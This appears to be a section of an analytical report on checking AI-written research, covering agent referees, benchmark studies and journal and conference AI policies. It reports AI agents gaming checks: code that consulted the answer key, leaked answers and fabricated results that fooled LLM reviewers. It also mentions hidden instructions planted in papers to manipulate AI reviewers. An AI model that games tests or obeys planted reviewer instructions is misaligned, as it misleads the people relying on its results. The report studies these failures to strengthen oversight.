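Claims about data can also be refuted without seeing the training data. Zhang and Li predicted how a grounded agent would respond to altered data and showed that commercial models often failed to respond that way. Mossel's own examples suggest that disclosing training data is not always necessary. He cites AlphaTensor, which searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, and GNoME, which predicted new crystals. Outside experts examined both systems' results and challenged their novelty. Neither system was a language model, though, so these cases show how to test novelty but not how to detect recall.

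Even full disclosure would not settle every dispute. Mossel concedes that a result may appear in the training data in different words or another language, which makes it hard to find. In the co-scientist case, a search would find the 2023 paper, but people would still disagree about how far the AI's result went beyond it.

The case for disclosure is strongest when the possible source is private. Mestre cannot tell from published papers whether Claude learned from his conversations, and only Anthropic has the records that could show it.

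## Dividing the checking between AI reviewers and human experts

The argument over Claude's viral DNA pattern involved biologists, company records and much public comment, but most checks on a paper need far less. A program can look up a reference or re-run a script at almost no cost, and language models now review whole papers for a few cents each. Expert time costs more, so it matters which checks machines can do well enough alone.

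### Agents that refereed each other

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint released in November 2026 by the paper-sharing site alphaXiv and a group of universities, reports the largest trial so far. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 936 agents in 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks producing 936 studies with code and data. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

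The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. At a minute per number, one person would need about 16 working years to check it. Agents recomputed some of the headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. The experiments suited this kind of check because most used small open models that anyone could run. Most of the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed provide much less material for a machine to check.

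One laboratory also founded a journal, whose agent referees wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in total. Some referees, who read only the text of a paper, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. An objection therefore hardly changed the odds that a draft was broken (the ratio of the two rates is 1.1). The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". In a research loop that learned from these reviews, an agent would get almost no reward for disclosing a weakness.

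Reading the code worked better. When the referees stopped during a billing problem, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One submission's program was meant to verify answers but looked them up in the answer key. Another's prompt contained the functions the model was supposed to discover, and the third's script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor's warning prompted another agent to check one of its own papers, which it withdrew because benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. With the leak removed, accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

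Agents have found similar mismatches in human work. According to a Chinese news report by 程 (2026), *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, a company used agents to re-run papers presented as talks at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. One paper's main claimed advantage was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. The agents reproduced at least 80% of the claims in only eight of the 92 papers that had five or more checkable claims. Many failures had ordinary causes, such as missing files, and four papers depended on models that were no longer available.

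### Turning an objection into a test

A guest editor at the agents' journal turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that came with the papers. The scripts overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor.

The referees' labels were useful, but about half of the major criticisms were wrong, and testing only the major ones would have missed 24 of the 101 criticisms that mattered. A script can contain mistakes too, so a person should read it before announcing that a paper is wrong.

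In the forecasting example, an AI referee might object that the baseline was trained on less data than the weather model. A script could settle this by retraining the baseline on all three years of data, and the weather model's gain would disappear.

Scripts are less useful for checking what a result means. Of 552 abstracts by the agents that reported a null result (no statistically significant effect), 68% treated it as proof that no effect existed. Suppose a fair test of the weather model found a gain of 2%, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. The true effect could be anywhere from a 2% loss to a 6% gain, so the test would be too small to show that weather doesn't matter. A paper could report all these numbers correctly and still draw that conclusion.

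Some agents also mistook equipment faults for findings. In one case, they plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The plot would match the log, so only someone who asked what the errors were would see the problem.

### Flawed work that looks sound

In a 2025 experiment called BadScientist, an agent wrote papers with fabricated results, and LLM reviewers accepted many of them. Those reviewers are now old models, but *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reported in July that the problem had not gone away. Some authors also try to manipulate the reviewer directly. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) mentions instructions hidden in published figures, where an AI reviewer may read and follow them.

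Newer models do better when the task is narrow. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers and planted one flaw in a copy of each. Models saw each of the 1,858 pairs in both orders and had to pick the sound version both times. Claude Opus 5 did so for 77.9% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Human checkers judged about 86% of the pairs valid, so invalid pairs may account for some of the errors.

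Choosing between a flawed design and a sound copy is easier than ordinary reviewing, where the reviewer has no sound copy for comparison. The models tended to prefer a flawed design if it looked more specific, transparent or conventional, and an agent can easily make a bad experiment look that way. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 real proposals for *SoundnessBench* and found the models persistently too optimistic about whether the methods were sound.

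Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agent society's research was more rigorous than people's. That finding comes from two Gemini models, which compared the texts of 202 agent studies with 202 human preprints and rated the agents' work about two points higher for rigour on a ten-point scale. But in the same project, none of 21 text-only judging set-ups passed a simple check that used text with its words scrambled, so the ratings may partly reflect how rigorous the papers sound.

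The evidence that the agents' work was less original is somewhat better. Of 125 agent studies on continual learning (how models learn new things without forgetting old ones), 20% introduced something new, such as a method or benchmark, compared with 90% of 166 human papers on the subject. The comparison was unequal, though, because major conferences had already selected the human papers.

### Judging which research is worth doing

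Researchers also have to decide whether a question is worth asking, and no script can settle that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

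The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. The models' agreement rates have a margin of error of about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. They based this estimate on scores from researchers outside the original discussion pair, often a different person for each proposal. On the 50 comparisons where one outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

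One commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the model had a proper chance to judge the proposals. By the commenter's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and had no web search. The labels are also preferences, so a model that disagrees with them could turn out to be right.

Still, greater general ability has not obviously helped. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks.

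In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed and ranked 415 small experiments based on seven papers about language processing, and a separate agent attempted all of them, including those ranked last. The models' top-ranked experiments did better than a random pick, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the experiment each model had proposed first. Other models judged which experiments had been valuable, so this evidence is also weak.

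Human experts aren't fully reliable either. Before discussion, the researchers in the TASTE study agreed with each other only an estimated 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they talked and Baig and colleagues kept only the confident judgments. Some disagreements came from one person misreading a proposal, which a short conversation can fix.

### The 872 errors in astrophysics

An AI reviewer that reports errors everywhere can do as much harm as one that misses them. In November 2026, the entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced that an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. He mentioned 150,000 indexed papers and 50,000 audited ones. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that the audit had screened most of the 50,000 only for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and had found very little.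 The 872 errors came from 659 papers, an average of more than one major error per paper. Those papers included the 200 most cited, which are some of the most closely read work in the field.

Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the errors. The first concerned a 2015 paper about how the chemical make-up of galaxies relates to their mass. Claude had objected that the paper's simulations matched observations only because the comparison mixed calibrations (ways of converting measured light into chemical abundances). Torrey thought the paper's description of the match was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. Claude's proposed correction relied heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing because each one has known problems. Torrey had little reason to protect the paper, since he had co-written another that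 criticized its claim.

This shows that the list contains false alarms, but not how many, because Torrey looked at only a few papers, all of them familiar. A random sample would give an estimate. If specialists checked 50 randomly chosen reported errors and 20 were real, the true share would probably be between 26% and 54%, or roughly 230 to 470 of the 872. At an hour each, the sample would take 50 hours to check, and the whole list would take 872 hours, or about 22 working weeks. Handmer could have had a sample checked before publishing the total.

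AI reviewers have done better in mathematics. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen papers and then checked its findings by hand. The AI had flagged mistakes in five papers, and the mistakes in all five were real. One was in a proof that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written and had long been unsure about. This result is encouraging, but if only 55% of such flags were right, all five would still be right about one time in twenty. AI may have done better here partly because a mathematician can follow a disputed step to its end, while the choice of a calibration depends on experience that astronomers rarely write down.

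A count of errors also means little unless someone sorts them by severity. The checker behind the 99.2% in the Chinese report's headline, which ran on GPT-5, flagged at least one objective error in almost every AI paper it examined. Knowing that a paper was flagged therefore tells a reader almost nothing. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) gives a more useful breakdown for mathematics. In 656 papers from before August 2026, an AI search for counterexamples found some problem in 64%:

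| What the search found | Before August 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| A gap in the wording, though the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim that needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The newer papers may be better because many mathematicians now check their drafts with a model before posting them. But the fall in serious errors is based on only two papers in the later group, so its size is uncertain.

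### What happens when the pile grows

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours. A referee who spent one working day on each manuscript would need about three years to read them all, so the quick withdrawals are little evidence of how many errors remain.

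Ordinary journals have the same problem on a smaller scale. telescoper (2026), who edits a journal swamped with AI-assisted papers, writes in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* that much of the growth in papers comes from people who can now quickly produce plausible but scientifically flawed articles. Good scientists who use AI to work faster are not the problem there.

Human checking will probably get worse as volume rises. If the number of papers doubles and the number of referees stays the same, each paper gets half the time. Referees also can't rely on poor writing as a warning sign, because a careless AI-written paper can be as well written as a careful one. False alarms add to the work and reduce trust in the flags. After dismissing nine out of ten flags, as the experts in the cancer-registry study did, a person may not check the next one carefully.

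Psychologists have found in experiments modelled on baggage screening that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Someone who has just confirmed 50 correct numbers may well read the next one less carefully.

There is little direct evidence from science, though. An editor's account shows that submissions have risen but doesn't show that referees have become less accurate, and searching an X-ray image is different from reading a paper. There is clearer evidence that people miss a lot even when they are looking for something wrong. When Dai and colleagues asked a panel to pick out altered records of agents' work, the panel flagged only 37% of them.

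### How many claims to check

Nobody has to check everything to learn whether a body of work is sloppy. If a share *d* of all claims is defective and a checker examines *n* of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one defect = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If 5% of claims are defective, checking 59 random claims gives a 95% chance of finding at least one defect, because the chance that all 59 are sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. This assumes that the checker recognizes every defect in the sample. A checker who recognizes only 37% of them, like Dai and colleagues' panel, needs a sample almost three times as large for the same chance.

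| Share of claims that are defective | Sample needed, perfect checker | Sample needed, checker who recognizes 37% of defects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 80 |
| 5% | 59 | 161 |
| 1% | 299 | 809 |

Finding no defects in a random sample of 59 claims suggests that fewer than 5% of all the claims are defective, but it doesn't show that any particular unchecked claim is correct. The AI-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined had about 147 numbers each, so a random sample of 59 from one paper has only a 40% chance of including the number that the conclusion depends on. It is better to check every claim behind the main conclusion and sample the rest.

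Checkers should spread their sample across many papers, because defects cluster within papers. Suppose one paper in 20 used the wrong data throughout and the others are fine. A checker who reads 20 claims in each of three papers has only a 14% chance of including a bad paper. Checking one claim in each of 60 papers would also take 60 checks, but would raise that chance to 95%. The checker should also choose the sample after the agent has submitted its work, so that the agent can't take extra care over the claims it knows someone will read.

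### A working division

| Task | Who does it first | When a person takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run the code and recompute the numbers | A program | The run fails or gives a different result |
| Look up references and match numbers to logs | A program | Nothing matches, or the match may come from the wrong experiment |
| Compare the described method with the code | An AI reviewer with access to the code | The reviewer reports a mismatch |
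| Look for weaknesses in the design | An AI reviewer, which also writes a test for each objection | A test overturns the conclusion, or no test is possible |
| Decide what the result means | An expert | From the start |
| Decide whether the question matters and whether the experiment tested it | Two experts, who judge separately and then talk | From the start |

Human experts should also check a random sample of the work that AI reviewers have approved. Models share blind spots, and without this check nobody would notice an error that all of them miss.

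Disagreement between models can help decide which papers experts read first. An expert's hour is probably better spent on a paper that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 disagreed about than on one chosen at random.

In the forecasting example, machines could do most of the checking. They could re-run the code, find the baseline's figure in its source, and retrain the baseline on three years of data once a reviewer had suggested it. A person who knows the electricity business might ask whether average hourly error was the right thing to measure. The company may care mostly about a few very cold evenings, when a shortage is expensive, and a model with a lower average error can still be worse on those evenings.

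## What journals and conferences require, and what each requirement shows

People who check a paper from outside depend on what its authors provide, and journals and conferences largely decide what that is. At the end of 2026, they ask for code and data, an account of how the authors used AI, and a named person who takes responsibility for the content when work is AI-assisted. Some venues also run their own checks. A paper can meet all of these requirements and still make a false claim, because each requirement covers something narrower than whether the claim is true.

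### Code and data

Code and data are the best evidence that the work took place, but only if the release is complete. *Beyond the Text* (2026) compares agent-written papers with their code, and started with 188 repositories (folders of code and results) that research agents had produced. Only 96 contained enough evidence to audit. Of the rest, three had no report, ten had no source code, and 79 lacked a dataset or a saved model. Most of those 79 would probably satisfy a rule that required only a link to the code.

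Ding and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a repository counts only if it includes the software environment, scripts and data needed to re-run the claimed result. The forecasting paper could meet even this standard while still making the mistake of giving its two models different amounts of training data. A reader might notice the mistake once everything was released, but would have to check the data folder and the cited source.

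### Agents4Science, where AI had to be the first author

Almost all journals and conferences refuse to list an AI system as an author. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* argues that this policy encourages researchers to hide or play down what AI did. The conference, which researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI held online in October 2025, therefore required an AI system as first author. It told authors that the AI should write the code and the paper and make the figures, while people could offer ideas and check its work. It excluded papers that relied heavily on laboratory experiments by people, and with them much research based on physical measurements.

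*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three LLM reviewers, running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the remaining 253 from 1 to 6. Human experts, who did not see the LLM reviews, then reviewed the 79 papers that averaged at least 4. The organizers accepted 48.

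Authors had to grade AI's share of the work on the hypothesis, experimental design, data analysis and writing, each from A (at least 95% human) to D (at least 95% AI). The conference combined the four grades into an autonomy score out of 12.

| Authors' own account of AI's share | All complete submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| At least 50% at every stage | 56.7% | 55.3% |

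Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the better papers had more human involvement. The difference in the first row is about four accepted papers, so it could be chance, and the second row shows almost no difference. Submitting authors also rated the AI's share of the work themselves. The conference required AI-led research, so they had a reason to overstate that share, just as authors elsewhere have a reason to understate it.

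The LLM reviewers' scores differed widely. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30 and Gemini 4.23, so a paper could reach the human experts with a 6 from Gemini and a 3 each from GPT-5 and Claude. On the papers that people also reviewed, GPT-5 and Claude differed from the human score by about one point on average, but Gemini differed by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it included only the positive results.

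The LLM reviewers found contradictions inside papers, such as a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in the table. They may also have rejected good work. No human expert reviewed the 174 papers below the cut-off, so the conference's figures can't show how often this happened.

The organizers also searched the web for every reference in the 253 papers. They found a match for every reference in 111 papers (about 44%) and flagged at least one reference in each of the others. Everyone who submitted a paper had completed a checklist on methods and ethics and another on AI involvement, yet most of the papers still had flagged references. A flagged reference isn't necessarily fabricated, since a real work with a garbled title can also fail to match, and a match shows only that the cited work exists.

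Another program checked for hidden instructions to the LLM reviewers and found them in two papers, neither of which the organizers accepted. An AI agent also audited submitted code. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* lists the audit results next to each paper's reviews and autonomy scores. Bianchi and colleagues report how many papers had suspect references but give no totals for the code audit, so their account doesn't show how many papers had code that failed to support the results.

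### CAISc 2026 and the problems a program can check

The Conference for AI Scientists (CAISc), held online in July 2026, built on Agents4Science. Its organizers include Trehan and Chopra, who had tried to produce AI-written papers themselves. CAISc 2026's *Call For Papers* divides submissions into two tracks:

| | Verifiable problems | Open-ended problems |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Packing shapes tightly, improving a bound on a mathematical constant, proving a formal conjecture | Theory, experiments and new methods |
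| First check | A program compares the solution with the best human or machine result | A panel of AI reviewers |
| Final check | Human experts | Human experts |

CAISc 2026's *Conference For AI Scientists* also requires authors in the verifiable track to submit a manuscript and a solution that a program can check. Researchers at the organizing institutions build the checking programs, so authors don't write their own tests.

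For a packing problem, the solution could be a list of coordinates. A program can confirm that no shapes overlap and measure the space they take up, however the agent found the arrangement. But the manuscript might give a false account of why the method works, or present as new an arrangement that somebody published last year. If the organizers' baseline is out of date, the program will also wrongly report an improvement. The human review that follows has to check for these problems.

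Authors in both tracks fill in three checklists. The first covers the AI models, their roles and their autonomy, the second records where people intervened, and the third covers responsibility and the information needed to repeat the research. A paper qualifies if an AI system is the primary author or did a significant part of the work. This rule is looser than the one at Agents4Science, which makes the list of human interventions more important, because without it a reader could not tell whether the agent found a result or a person steered it there.

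CAISc's public descriptions of these checklists don't mention the number of attempts behind a result. That number matters a great deal in the open-ended track, where a lucky run can look like progress, but hardly matters in the verifiable track, because a packing's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts it took.

Both pages date from before the conference and contain no acceptance figures or results of checks, so we can use them to judge the design but not how well it worked. The design uses a strong external check in the track where one exists and is explicit that the other track has none.

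### NeurIPS and the question of who wrote the text

Other venues require people to do more of the work. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of mainly reporting results. Authors in that track could use AI in their research, but they had to write the paper themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The track's chairs argued that AI-written text is often slick but can depart from what its authors meant, and that reviewers then have to check it.

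The chairs enforced the rule with Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. Pangram divides a paper into passages, estimates the probability that each one contains AI text, and flags those above 75%. A paper's score is the share of its passages that Pangram flags. With the standard passage length of 250 to 350 words, 273 of 969 submissions scored 100%.

A long passage can get a flag because of a few AI-written sentences. The chairs therefore repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They then combined the scores with other evidence:

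| Pangram score | Other evidence | Outcome | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had several solo papers in the track, or another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | The author denied using AI or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors could document their work | 123 |

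The 178 outright rejections made up 18.4% of submissions and are the clearest evidence of enforcement at any of these venues. They also show that a declaration is weak evidence of compliance, since all authors had to attest that they had followed the rule and the chairs concluded that they could not rely on those attestations.

To check whether Pangram would lead them to reject honest authors, the chairs ran it on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. None scored 50% or more. That could still happen by chance if the false-positive rate were just under 2%, although the shorter passages and higher thresholds used for most rejections should make errors rarer. Because these papers were written without a chatbot, they don't show how Pangram treats a human draft that a model has polished. To test that, the chairs had GPT-5.5 edit ten short passages in various permitted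 ways, and Pangram flagged none of them.

Ten passages are too few to rule out a substantial error rate. Scattered errors would not get a paper rejected, because rejection requires flags on at least half of its passages. The risk is greater for an author whose edited style triggers false flags throughout the paper.

The second row of the table is harder to defend. Two papers with the same score could have different outcomes because one paper's author had another submission rejected. That history may make a breach more likely, but it is not evidence about the paper in question.

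For each of the 123 borderline papers, authors could submit an online draft with its version history. They had to identify a version from before AI was involved, another from just after the AI's largest edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. The chairs expect such audit trails to become standard.

Even a perfect detector would establish only who wrote the words, not whether the claims are true, because people can write false papers and an AI can accurately describe a sound experiment. The rule makes more sense for position papers, where the argument is the main contribution, than for papers whose claims depend on a log.

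Some restrictions go further and cover the research itself. A Chinese preprint platform for music research announced on October 11 that authors may not use AI to produce a paper's core theory, original views or main conclusions (岳, 2026, *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制*). Agents4Science required AI to make roughly these contributions. Neither rule can be enforced from the finished text, because the text doesn't show where an idea came from. Other journals concentrate on disclosure. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026), an editorial of December 2, outlines changes to the publisher's AI policies and clarifies how they apply to AI use and disclosures in manuscripts.

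### A named person who answers for the paper

The preprint server arXiv, where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, allows authors to use AI. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who don't check what the AI produced. The ban enforces a rule that each of a paper's authors "takes full responsibility for all its contents", however they were generated (quoted in FlowingData, 2026).

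The evidence has to be incontrovertible. The examples in CERN Courier (2026) are invented references and leftover comments from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Dietterich argues that if authors left such things in, readers can't trust anything else in the paper.

This is a reasonable inference, but the absence of leftover comments doesn't show that an author checked the results, because an author can delete the comments in a minute without checking anything. A high threshold protects innocent authors from a severe penalty, but it catches mainly the careless. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

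Invented references may also become a less useful warning sign. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from specialized academic search tools and found that these tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. They can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. As more authors switch to these tools, papers could pass reference checks more often even if their claims are no better supported.

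In October 2026, the Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* (科学技术与工程) adopted a broader definition that covers some of these cases. According to 岳, the editors count a reference as forged if:

- the work does not exist, or its bibliographic details are invented;
- the work is real, but the author has deliberately misrepresented its content to support an argument;
- the author has padded the list with works they did not read;
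- the author took the citation from another paper and presents it as first-hand.

The editors reject a manuscript with forged references and add its authors to a list of offenders. If the paper is already published, they retract it and remove the online version. All its authors face a ban from the society's journals, either for three to five years or permanently, and the editors may also inform the authors' employers and funders.

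Only the first of these offences is easy to detect by machine. An editor has to read a source to establish that somebody misrepresented it, and has to know what the author intended to establish that the misrepresentation was deliberate. A bibliography doesn't show which works the author read. The penalties are harsher than arXiv's, but most of the definition depends on evidence that editors will rarely have.

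The history journal *Shilin* (史林) forbids authors to use AI to generate, restore or colour historical photographs, maps and archive pages. This rule is easier to check because the editors can ask for the original scan, and comparing two images is much simpler than reconstructing what an author read. *Shilin* also does not accept an AI tool as an author.

That refusal is compatible with Agents4Science's practice because authorship serves two purposes. Listing a model first shows that it did most of the work, while listing a human identifies who must answer questions, issue a correction or accept a ban, none of which a model can meaningfully do. Neither name is evidence that a claim is true. Requiring a human author can still improve papers indirectly, if that person has something to lose and enough time to check.

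The people who run the servers are also running short of time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that these led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Since October 1, arXiv has limited how often each person can submit. 闻 (2026) gives the limit as two papers a month, including any that moderators reject, and no more than three under way at once. Submissions in the artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years. Part of the problem was thin papers, including single studies split into several papers.

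Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The limit gives people a reason to combine fragments into one paper and to submit their best work first. But it doesn't check the content of the papers, and five colleagues could presumably still submit ten a month between them.

### What transcripts and dated records show about recall

Code and signatures reveal little about whether an agent discovered a result or remembered it. To tell which, a checker needs to know which model did the work, what it read, and in what order it reached its conclusions. CAISc's checklist on AI involvement gives the model's name, so a reader can compare the date its training ended with the date the result was first published. The full transcript provides the other two pieces of information.

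A published transcript could have shown from the start that Google's co-scientist was working with the team's 2023 paper when it proposed the phage-tail hypothesis. In the forecasting example, the transcript might show that, before opening any data, the agent had already said that weather drives demand. The conclusion would then come at least partly from memory, even if the later analysis was careful.

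The opposite finding, that an agent mentions weather only after running the analysis, is weaker evidence. The agent may still have relied on what it already knew, because a model doesn't write down everything that influences its answer. Similarly, a dated plan can prove that a prediction came before the experiment, but the agent may have taken the prediction from a published result it remembers. Searchable training data, which Mossel wants developers to publish, would help check whether the agent could have seen the result.

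An author can also stage a version history. They could ask a chatbot for an outline, retype it as the "pre-AI" version of a paper, and then let the model expand it in the same document. The version history would look just as NeurIPS requires. If the online editor also logged typing and pasting, the history would be more convincing, but an author determined to deceive could retype the model's text.

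### Ding and colleagues' reporting checklist

Ding and colleagues combine several of these requirements in a checklist for papers about research agents. Each item lists a fault and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept.

| What authors should report | Fault it targets | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where people stepped in | Hidden human work | A list of every point |
| Code | A run nobody can repeat | A repository that runs |
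| Seeds or execution traces | A run nobody can repeat | A record that allows a re-run |
| How they checked novelty | A known result presented as new | The method, and an independent check of a sample |
| Attempts and selection | The best of many runs presented as typical | The number of attempts and the rule for choosing |
| Source and strength of the baseline | A comparison with a weak rival | The baseline's origin and how much tuning it had |
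| Independence of the reviewer | A system that approves its own work | An evaluator other than the generator |
| Hypotheses registered in advance | Bias in the choice of problem | A dated registration |

Each of the first five items has a count of how many of the 24 systems met it. The most common was the statement of where people stepped in, which 88% of the systems included. The last three items are proposals and have no count.

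The checklist's instructions matter as much as its items. Authors should name the literature they searched for earlier work and list any changes they or the agent made to the baseline.

The agent could have filled in the checklist truthfully without noticing the mistake in the forecasting paper. It could name the published source of the baseline and report that it did no tuning and changed nothing. These answers would be true, but they wouldn't reveal that the comparison was unfair, because no item explicitly covers whether both models had the same training data. A reviewer who asked about the baseline's strength might well have discovered the problem. A simple addition to the checklist would be a line for each difference between the conditions of the two tests.

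### Meeting a requirement with a false claim

| Requirement | Question it answers | How authors can meet it when the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | Did the work take place, and does it give this result? | The code runs an unfair comparison |
| A solution that a program checks | Does this solution meet the stated test? | The solution is valid, but the paper's explanation of it is wrong |
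| A statement of AI use | Which steps do the authors attribute to AI? | They describe a bad experiment honestly |
| Full transcripts | What did the agent read and write, and when? | The agent misreads its results in full view |
| A plan registered in advance | Did the prediction come before the result? | The plan contains a flawed test |
| A named human author | Who answers for errors? | The person signs without checking |
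| A reference check | Do the cited works exist? | A real work doesn't support the statement |
| A limit on AI-written text | Did a person write the paper? | The person writes something false |
| An independent reviewer | Did someone other than the generator accept the work? | The reviewer misses the same flaw |
| A cap on submissions | How many papers must moderators handle? | The author submits two false papers a month |

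The requirements differ in how much effort it takes to meet them with a false paper. Authors can pass a reference check with a good search tool. But to fake complete code, data and logs that give the reported result, they have to construct a consistent experiment, which in some cases is harder than doing the real one. Code and data therefore deserve more weight than a declaration, although a false claim can come with either.

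### Cost, secrecy and dishonest authors

Complete records cost money to store and take time to prepare, which will burden small research groups more than large companies. Software that saves the record during the work removes much of this burden. Venues can also require authors to keep a record but ask for it only when something looks wrong or the paper comes up in a random audit, much as NeurIPS asked for a version history in 123 cases.

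The NeurIPS chairs argue that authors who use AI extensively should document their work, because the research community should not have to do the work of separating responsible use from irresponsible use. This argument is strongest when AI has saved the authors weeks of writing, and weaker when someone needed a model to translate a paper, since native English speakers can avoid the extra paperwork.

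Some data can't be public, such as patient records or an electricity company's readings from individual homes. Authors can still release the code with artificial data in the same format, which lets readers see what the program does but not check whether the reported result is real. To check the result, someone with lawful access has to run the code on the real data. The electricity company could retrain the baseline on all three years and publish only the two average errors. Readers would then have to trust the company instead of the agent.

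Anonymous review creates a similar but smaller problem. CAISc reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, but logs are full of user names and file paths that could identify the authors. Removing these means editing a record that was supposed to be untouched. Authors could instead deposit a hash of the original log when they submit the paper and release the log after the decision, so anyone could confirm it was the same file.

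Studies that rely on commercial models are also hard to repeat, because a provider can change or withdraw the model. A venue that banned such papers would exclude much of current AI research, including most of what Agents4Science accepted. If the prompts and replies are saved, others can still repeat the analysis, but once the model is gone they can't run new tests of a claim about how it generally behaves. Repeating part of the study with an open model would at least show whether the finding depends on one product.

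The hardest objection to disclosure forms is that only honest authors fill them in truthfully. A declaration alone does little about this, and can make it worse if reviewers punish authors for what they admit. NeurIPS partly avoided the problem by treating false or missing declarations as evidence. Under the published thresholds, an author with a detector score of 60% was rejected if they had denied using AI, but not if they had declared some use. Disclosure therefore had a practical benefit, but only because the chairs had a detector to check it against.

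Random audits also reach authors whose papers look clean. If a venue audited 5% of its papers, someone who submitted two false papers every month would have a 71% chance of facing at least one audit within a year, compared with 5% for someone who submitted a single false paper. Audits are therefore a much better defence against people who produce many false papers than against a researcher who cheats once, and they work only if the auditor recognizes the fault.
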